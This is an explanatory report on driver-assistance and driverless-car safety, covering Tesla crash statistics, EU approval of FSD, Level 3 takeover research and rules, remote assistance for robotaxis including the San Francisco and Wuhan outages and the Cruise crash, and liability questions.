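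Two fatal crashes from October 2025 show how little outsiders can learn from the public records. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Teslas, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live motorway lanes. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla had the crash descriptions and software versions redacted as confidential. Some cars stop in their lane when a driver doesn't respond to warnings, but the public reports don't show whether that happened here. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes and made the same complaint about redactions.

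Under American reporting rules, a crash counts as happening with the system "engaged" if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if it was off at impact. This stops a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but it also includes crashes that the driver caused.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may be an example. A Tesla Model 3 failed to turn where a residential street ended and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police about passing out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* (2026). In July, however, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph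 where the limit was 30. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

The pedal data make it unlikely that FSD chose that speed, but they don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its systems make driving much safer. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, against an American average of one for every 702,000 miles. Its newer European figures cover 70,000 users and 102 million km. They show 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven cars, according to EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site.

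The main objection is that the two groups drive in different places. To see how much this can matter, assume that cars crash once per million km on motorways and four times per million km in cities, whether or not the automation is on. Drivers use the automation for trips that are 90% motorway, and drive by hand on trips that are 20% motorway. The crash rates per million km are then:

- with automation: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3
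- by hand: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4

Automated driving looks 2.6 times safer although it has made no difference. This objection is stronger for Autopilot than for FSD, which drivers also use in cities. But FSD drivers can still choose to take over in snow or at a confusing junction, and those difficult kilometres then count as manual driving. Comparisons with a national average have further problems, because Teslas are newer than the average car and have emergency braking, their owners differ in age and income, and Tesla doesn't count crashes the way the police do. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some earlier Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of the advantage disappeared.

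The European figures also cover too little driving to show much about deaths. In much of western Europe, about five people die for every billion km driven. At that rate, about half a death would be expected over 102 million km, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. Tesla also reports that 98% of driving with FSD was at or below the median speed of traffic, but this doesn't show that the cars kept to the speed limit on roads where most people speed.

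A fairer comparison would match trips by road, weather, time of day and type of car, and would include crashes that happen soon after the driver takes over. Tesla has the data to do this. Even then, the comparison would measure how safe the car and driver are together, not how safely the car could drive alone.

### The European rules and the Dutch approval

In the United States, carmakers certify their own systems and NHTSA investigates afterwards, while in Europe an authority must approve a system before sale. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets common rules for "driver control assistance systems", a category that covers Level 2. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a disengaged driver with increasing urgency, and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. It must also prevent persistently inattentive drivers from using the system. Manufacturers must report safety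 problems that arise in use and may not describe a system in ways that mislead people about what it can do.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests on a track and public roads. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take it back at once, and sensors monitor their eyes and hands. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive can't use the system for a while. RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

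RDW says that strict monitoring makes FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. Popa reports that RDW kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check this claim. RDW also warns that the European software is not comparable with the American version. If so, both the American crashes and the billions of miles driven in America are weak evidence about how safe the European version is.

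Regulation 171 did not cover everything FSD does. Briefly's *Tesla says Europe could finally get FSD in 2026* reports that Tesla planned to seek exemptions for hands-off lane changes that the car starts itself, and for using Level 2 on roads that the rules did not fully cover. EU law allows such exemptions for new technology, but until the EU agrees, an approval that uses one is valid only in the country that grants it and in any others that choose to recognise it. An increase in the number of countries that allow FSD therefore does not mean that more of them have tested it independently. Slovenia, the sixth EU country to allow FSD, accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* (2026).

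The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of one national approval. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) reports that a Danish regulator was more impressed, writing that Teslas had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour. A good test drive is evidence about the car, but a regulator also needs to know how closely drivers will watch it after six months of good drives.

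The EU committee has still not voted. In October it set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion. Loupia (2026) mentions concerns about speed in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister supports a quick approval and that Tesla offered to change the system's name. The system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

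The next chance for a vote is 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. According to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch so far. If the EU refuses, its rules require RDW to withdraw the provisional approval six months later.

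## Handing control back to a driver who has looked away

Many drivers look away from the road when they use partial automation. Conditional automation (Level 3) allows this, so they can read or watch a film until a takeover request sounds. This spares them hours of dull monitoring, but they then have to resume driving after losing track of the traffic, which is an acute form of the out-of-the-loop problem. Safety depends on how long drivers need to take over and on what the car does in the meantime.

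### From the signal to steady driving

Suppose a driver is watching a film on a phone when the car's request to take over sounds. The driver has to notice it, look up, put the phone down, and return both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver then has to work out where the other cars are and why the system is handing back control, decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and, after acting, steady the car in its lane. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, describe a similar sequence. Some steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while looking up.

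Researchers stop timing at different points in this sequence. Some stop when the driver's hands touch the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the second definition in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite evidence that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Touching the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene.

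Neither definition covers the time a driver needs to drive well again. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirrors and changes lanes smoothly after four.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compiled the largest collection of results in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, covering Level 2 as well as higher levels, and obtained 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry.

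Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what makes people faster or slower.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at something hands-free, rather than doing no other task | 0.29 s slower |
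| Second takeover, rather than the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five studies or fewer.

The result in the first row reflects drivers' choices as well as their abilities. When drivers have more time, they use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. A slower takeover can therefore be a better one, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to aim for a low average takeover time. They also found that short warnings and heavy mental workload sometimes produced fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering.

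Holding a device slows a driver's takeover, because moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the signal. The researchers would forbid hand-held tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

The slowest drivers are most at risk, so an average takeover time can't show how much time is enough. In an invented example, takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one takeover in 47 would then last more than 7 seconds, and one in 370 more than 10. Real takeover times may have a longer tail, because the averages in the meta-analysis leave out people who never responded.

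The time budget is how long a driver has between the request to take over and the point where the system can't continue. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In ten studies that allowed the comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre safely.

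Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, and the review suggests that takeovers get worse again when the time budget is unnecessarily long. It proposes adapting the budget to the person and the traffic, so that a driver holding a phone on a busy road would get an earlier request. This could work for a motorway exit, which is known in advance, but not when a load falls off the lorry ahead, because the car can't detect the hazard any earlier.

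### An experiment with 57 drivers

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested how a driver's state of mind affects the different parts of a takeover. They put 57 licensed drivers in a simulator with a real seat, wheel and pedals, and three screens for the view outside. Each driver went through nine short sessions on a two-lane motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. The sessions combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of a memory task. In the harder versions, drivers watched a moving blue box and pressed a button whenever it returned to its position one or two steps earlier.

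At a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into each session, the simulator beeped three times and displayed a message, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. Drivers had to take control at once, change lanes to pass the crash and then switch the automation back on. The researchers recorded eye movements, steering and pedal use, and drivers rated their own performance after every session. The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. They excluded 16 in which drivers took over too early or forgot to press the mode button, and 31 with missing questionnaires or equipment faults.

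The researchers then used statistical models to predict each result from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and checked how much the predictions changed when they added situation awareness or "spare capacity". Spare capacity is the driver's ability to handle the takeover minus the demands of the situation. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in the reflexive early steps. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover, judged by both the drivers' own ratings and the car's path. A driver can evidently know what is happening and reach the controls quickly, but still have too little capacity left to steer well.

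Drivers rated their capability and performance in the same questionnaire, after the takeover, so someone who had just swerved badly might have given low marks for both. That would make the two look more closely related than they are. The eye-movement measures of capacity avoid this problem, but all the links are correlations.

The experiment also shares the usual limits of simulators. A fixed simulator can't reproduce the feel of braking, and nobody in it can get hurt. The drivers knew that a request would come within a minute and had nine chances to practise, whereas a car owner might get a request half an hour into a film, months after the previous one. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 92 tested the same people more than once, and only five used a real car. Practice makes drivers in simulators respond faster than they would on real roads, but the lack of danger may make them respond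 more slowly, so nobody can simply correct the figures.

Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that took an average of 1.14 seconds, according to a review by Liang and colleagues. But those drivers were probably trained staff who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone looking at a phone would take over.

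In *When Context Dominates*, another simulator study, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than the driver's secondary task did. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for crashed vehicles, the standard hazard in much of this research.

### What the car must do while it waits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited automated driving to 60 km/h, so automated driving was mostly useful in traffic jams. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes when it makes an emergency stop because its driver is unresponsive. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the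 two directions of traffic.

The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects a failure that affects the system or an unexpected problem it can't drive through, such as missing lane markings. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. It must also issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

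Drivers may look away but not sleep. The car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a takeover request.

The request to take over combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. If nobody has taken over ten seconds after the request started, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

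| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that does not slow down during the wait must therefore issue its request more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit. With the invented takeover times above, one request in 370 would end in a minimal risk manoeuvre, or about one a year for a driver who received one request a day.

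If a hazard appears much closer than 520 metres, the rules require the car to respond without relying on the driver. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. In the experiment with 57 drivers, the crash was seven seconds, or 194 metres, ahead at 100 km/h. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 96 metres. Experiments like this one make the driver the only protection against a collision, which Regulation 157 does not permit, but they are still useful for studying how well people drive after taking control.

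After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, without waiting the ten seconds. The United Nations text allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet the other requirements.

The rules also protect better against a driver who does nothing than against one who quickly does the wrong thing. A driver who is holding the wheel can end automated driving at any time by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough. If the driver takes hold of the wheel only after a request, the car hands over control once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road. Like the gaze cameras in Level 2 cars, this check can't show whether the driver has understood the scene. The car may suppress an input that it recognises is about to cause a collision, which should prevent some of the worst mistakes.

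Another provision is meant to prevent mode confusion. When the system switches off, it must not automatically hand over to a function that keeps steering or controlling speed, such as the partial automation in the same car. Otherwise, a driver could think the car was still monitoring the road when it had dropped to Level 2.

Future systems may fall under different rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt systems already approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

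### The first systems on sale and their withdrawal

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it reached American customers in late 2023, in the S-Class and the electric EQS, and was the first system in the United States to let drivers look away. Mercedes later raised the system's top speed to 95 km/h in Germany, but Carscoops reports that the American limit remained 60 km/h.

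BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a rival system for German customers, Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. According to BMWBLOG, it cost €5,110 and did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

Mercedes and BMW have since dropped these systems from new versions of their flagship cars. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class would have an advanced Level 2 system instead. EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose Drive Pilot later in 2026. BMW confirmed in March that the revised 7 Series would not have Personal Pilot L3. Carscoops reports a similar retreat by Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep.

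The companies gave mainly commercial reasons. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), both had concluded that Level 3 was expensive and that drivers could use it in few situations. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites changes among Mercedes's suppliers. None of these reports attributes the withdrawals to crashes during handovers. Mercedes calls its decision a pause and is developing both a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and a driverless Level 4 car.

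Safety may still have contributed indirectly. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the official explanation is too simple, because the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". Limiting the system to low speeds and fair weather makes a handover safer, but it also means the owner can rarely use it. A buyer may reasonably feel that €5,110 is too much for a system that doesn't work in the rain and offers few chances to watch a film.

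### Whether to skip this level

Some engineers favour going straight from partial automation to cars that never need their driver. In 2013 Google filmed employees testing an experimental motorway system. John Krafcik, the head of its successor Waymo, said in 2017 that some had put on make-up or fallen asleep at up to 56 mph, and that the company then abandoned features that required a driver to take over. Takeover experiments add to the case for this approach, because they show that people vary widely, that a quick response can be a bad one, and that no fixed warning suits everyone.

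Supporters of Level 3 can reply that the car keeps driving while the driver prepares to take over, for at least ten seconds in normal operation. It brakes for obstacles itself and stops if nobody responds. It also frees the driver from monitoring the road, which people do badly. Google had told its employees to watch the road, so its films are at least as strong an argument against Level 2, which requires drivers to do the same.

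If Level 4 cars replace Level 3 cars, the handover disappears. But with the advanced Level 2 systems that Mercedes and BMW now prefer, drivers must still take over, often without a request and with no guarantee of ten seconds to respond. Drivers in the Level 2 experiments responded faster, in 2.14 seconds on average compared with 2.80 at higher levels, but drivers at higher levels usually had more time and were more often doing another task. The averages also leave out hazards that Level 2 drivers never notice.

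Crash records can't settle the argument yet, because few people bought Level 3 systems and the systems worked mainly in slow traffic. The case for Level 3 is strongest in such traffic, since a car at 60 km/h can stop in 35 metres and the vehicles behind it are also moving slowly. At 130 km/h the system would be useful on far more journeys, but a car that could not reach the hard shoulder would end up stationary in front of fast traffic, like the Teslas in the two fatal crashes of October 2025. The safety of a faster Level 3 system will therefore depend heavily on how often the car can leave its lane before it stops.

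## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A Level 4 car never has to hand control to someone inside it, but its software still can't handle some situations, such as an oddly laid-out building site. Companies therefore employ people in offices to help. In remote driving, one of these people steers, accelerates and brakes over a mobile connection. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or makes a suggestion, and the car decides what to do with it and keeps driving itself.

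In remote assistance, the human advises and the machine acts, which reverses the roles in most advisory systems. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless lorries with the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to connection delays than remote advice is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 108 km/h covers nine metres in that time. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs information about which lane is closed.

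### How a Waymo car gets help

The car starts the process by sending a question to remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, where the car may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Waymo told Markey that a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

The system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the request. The agent can then answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. An answer usually arrives within seconds. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from American centres and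 250 from those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

The car keeps control while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before getting one. The car can also reject a suggestion or delay following it. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to follow a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the connection drops, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. When a car can't continue at all, a roadside crew retrieves it.

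Waymo's agents don't watch cars that are driving normally, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly. But they begin each request with no situation awareness and have only seconds to acquire it.

The car can reject an agent's answer, but it can still act on a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes.

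The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when its sensors contradict the advice, as they did with the cyclist. This is much harder when the car has asked for help because it can't interpret what its sensors detect. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators (Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). In Austin, the agent's answer determined whether the car moved, even though the agent never touched a control.

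### Tesla and Pony.ai

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla says they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. The car must be stationary before they start driving it. The low speed limit makes remote driving less dangerous, but staff still need to see what is close to the car, because at 10 mph it travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

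Tesla also put staff inside its cars. Its Austin service began in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla started giving some rides there without a monitor, but its San Francisco area service then still had an employee in the driver's seat, supervising a Level 2 system. A remote assistant who waits for requests can't replace that employee, because the employee has to notice mistakes the car has not detected.

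| Company | What remote staff can do | Whether they can move the car directly |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest lanes or paths | A tool can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; unused outside training as of February 2026 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and nudge the car | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Pony.ai | Give guidance and approve manoeuvres the car proposes | No |

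At Pony.ai, a Chinese company, remote assistants spend much of their time on passengers. For *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong interviewed assistants who remind riders about seat belts, calm nervous ones and help cars around temporary road closures. During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, the cars pulled over by themselves, but they all needed attention the same afternoon, and one assistant spent several hours checking them and calling the people inside.

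### How many cars one person can help

Researchers in robotics call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out". It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without help, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it when it needs help:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a car drives for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the fan-out is 31. While the assistant helps one car, the other 30 can drive, and the assistant returns to the first car just as it needs help again.

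This works only if requests never overlap. If they arrive at random, some cars have to wait while the assistant helps others. Suppose the neglect and interaction times follow exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory, with averages of 30 minutes and one minute. With 31 cars, each request then waits about four minutes on average before the assistant starts on it. With 20 cars, the wait falls to about a minute and a quarter. A company that wants quick answers must therefore employ more assistants than the formula gives.

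Waits get much longer when one event affects every car. By the formula, five assistants could look after 155 cars. But if even 100 of them ask for help at the same moment, and each request takes a minute, the queue takes 20 minutes to clear. The average car waits nine and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Published staffing figures are hard to compare. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six cars per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035. If Goldman counted all remote workers rather than only those on duty, the two figures are closer than they look, because one post staffed around the clock needs about four full-time workers.

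All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. That implies a fan-out of 25 to 50, but Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some room for busy periods.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

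Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests to remote agents rose well above normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a response. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

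Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the software could generally handle them. Having cars ask remote staff to confirm crossings made each crossing a little safer, but it also made the whole fleet depend on the same small group of people. If all 829 cars had asked at once, and 70 agents had each handled one request a minute, the queue would have taken 12 minutes to clear, and each car could then have asked again at the next junction.

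Under the regulator's definition, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these. Cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. This matches the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of a city hearing in March 2026, which counts at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

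The two accounts differ more on the consequences. Waymo declined to speculate about the emergency services' experience and mentioned two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the emergency services' way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker.

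More staff would not have solved every problem. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Stanford CIS argues against treating each car as a separate case, because some robotaxis blocked others and agents might have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Reducing requests is a better remedy than hiring, because no company will keep enough staff on duty for the worst hour of the year.

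### When the connection fails

A failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 seems to have had a different cause. About 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across the city, some on elevated roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours and whose calls to customer service went unanswered. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars from behind, but police reported no injuries.

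Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. If so, they stopped, as a minimal risk manoeuvre allows, but in places where stopping was dangerous. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts.

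China suspended new licences for Level 4 cars after the failure, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). By July it was granting them again (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to cope safely on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails (凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). American companies say their cars can already do this.

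### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and seriously injuring her.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by clearing the lane. No remote assistant chose or approved that movement. About three minutes later, the car sent the remote assistance centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise employees discovered the dragging from a longer recording early the next morning.

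Remote staff therefore could not have prevented the second injury, and at first they could not have known about it. Senior staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators later that day, but they did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

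In a more recent crash in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked, hit a student pedestrian and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waiting to move the car is safer because a person can check around it first. But Waymo also told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation, which is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath it.

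### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo has published by far the most evidence on how often driverless cars crash. It told Markey in February 2026 that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

Waymo's researchers make such comparisons by dividing the number of crashes the company must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by the distance driven. They calculate a human crash rate from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, then adjust it for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. This avoids much of the problem with Tesla's figures, which compare driving in different places.

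Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage is uncertain. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found a reduction of 85%, but with so few crashes the true figure could plausibly have been as low as about 40%. As with Tesla's European figures, 127 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths, since only one or two would be expected at the average American rate.

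Critics also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the objection about old cars by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with safety features such as emergency braking, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. However, Waymo took part in both studies, and its cars had driven mainly on city streets in places with little snow. The results also don't transfer to other companies. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million miles without an at-fault incident, but that is too few miles to establish a rate of serious injury.

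These figures measure the car and its remote staff together, since Waymo's cars had help available throughout. They also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco. Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is strong, and much stronger than the evidence for any partial automation system.

### Rules for remote staff

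Markey's office points out that the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. It also criticises Waymo for basing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in American road rules and keeps the most complex work in the United States. The agent who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan, so a rule about location would not have prevented that error. The NTSB is still investigating that incident and similar ones in Austin.

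Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the power cut showed that regulators need to control how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California already requires companies to train these workers, and its Public Utilities Commission is reviewing its robotaxi rules. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the review to address. Germany's rules go further. Since 2021, they have required each Level 4 vehicle to have a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch off its automated driving.

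A licence or training requirement applies to one worker at a time, whereas the San Francisco backlog came from a lack of capacity. Two months before the power cut, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed a more suitable test, that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. In a simulated blackout, a regulator could count how many cars ask for help at once and time how long the last one waits. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was preparing to serve many more places by August 2026, with cars going to 15 American cities.

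## Who is responsible when a person supervises

Regulators use training rules and simulated emergencies to prevent harm. When harm happens anyway, courts have to decide who is responsible. Under many laws, this depends partly on whether an algorithm advised a person or acted by itself. That distinction makes sense only if the person was really free to reject the advice.

One way to judge such a law is by whether it puts responsibility on someone who could have prevented the harm. Punishing anyone else is unfair and does little to prevent the next accident. Often more than one person or company could have prevented the harm.

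### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

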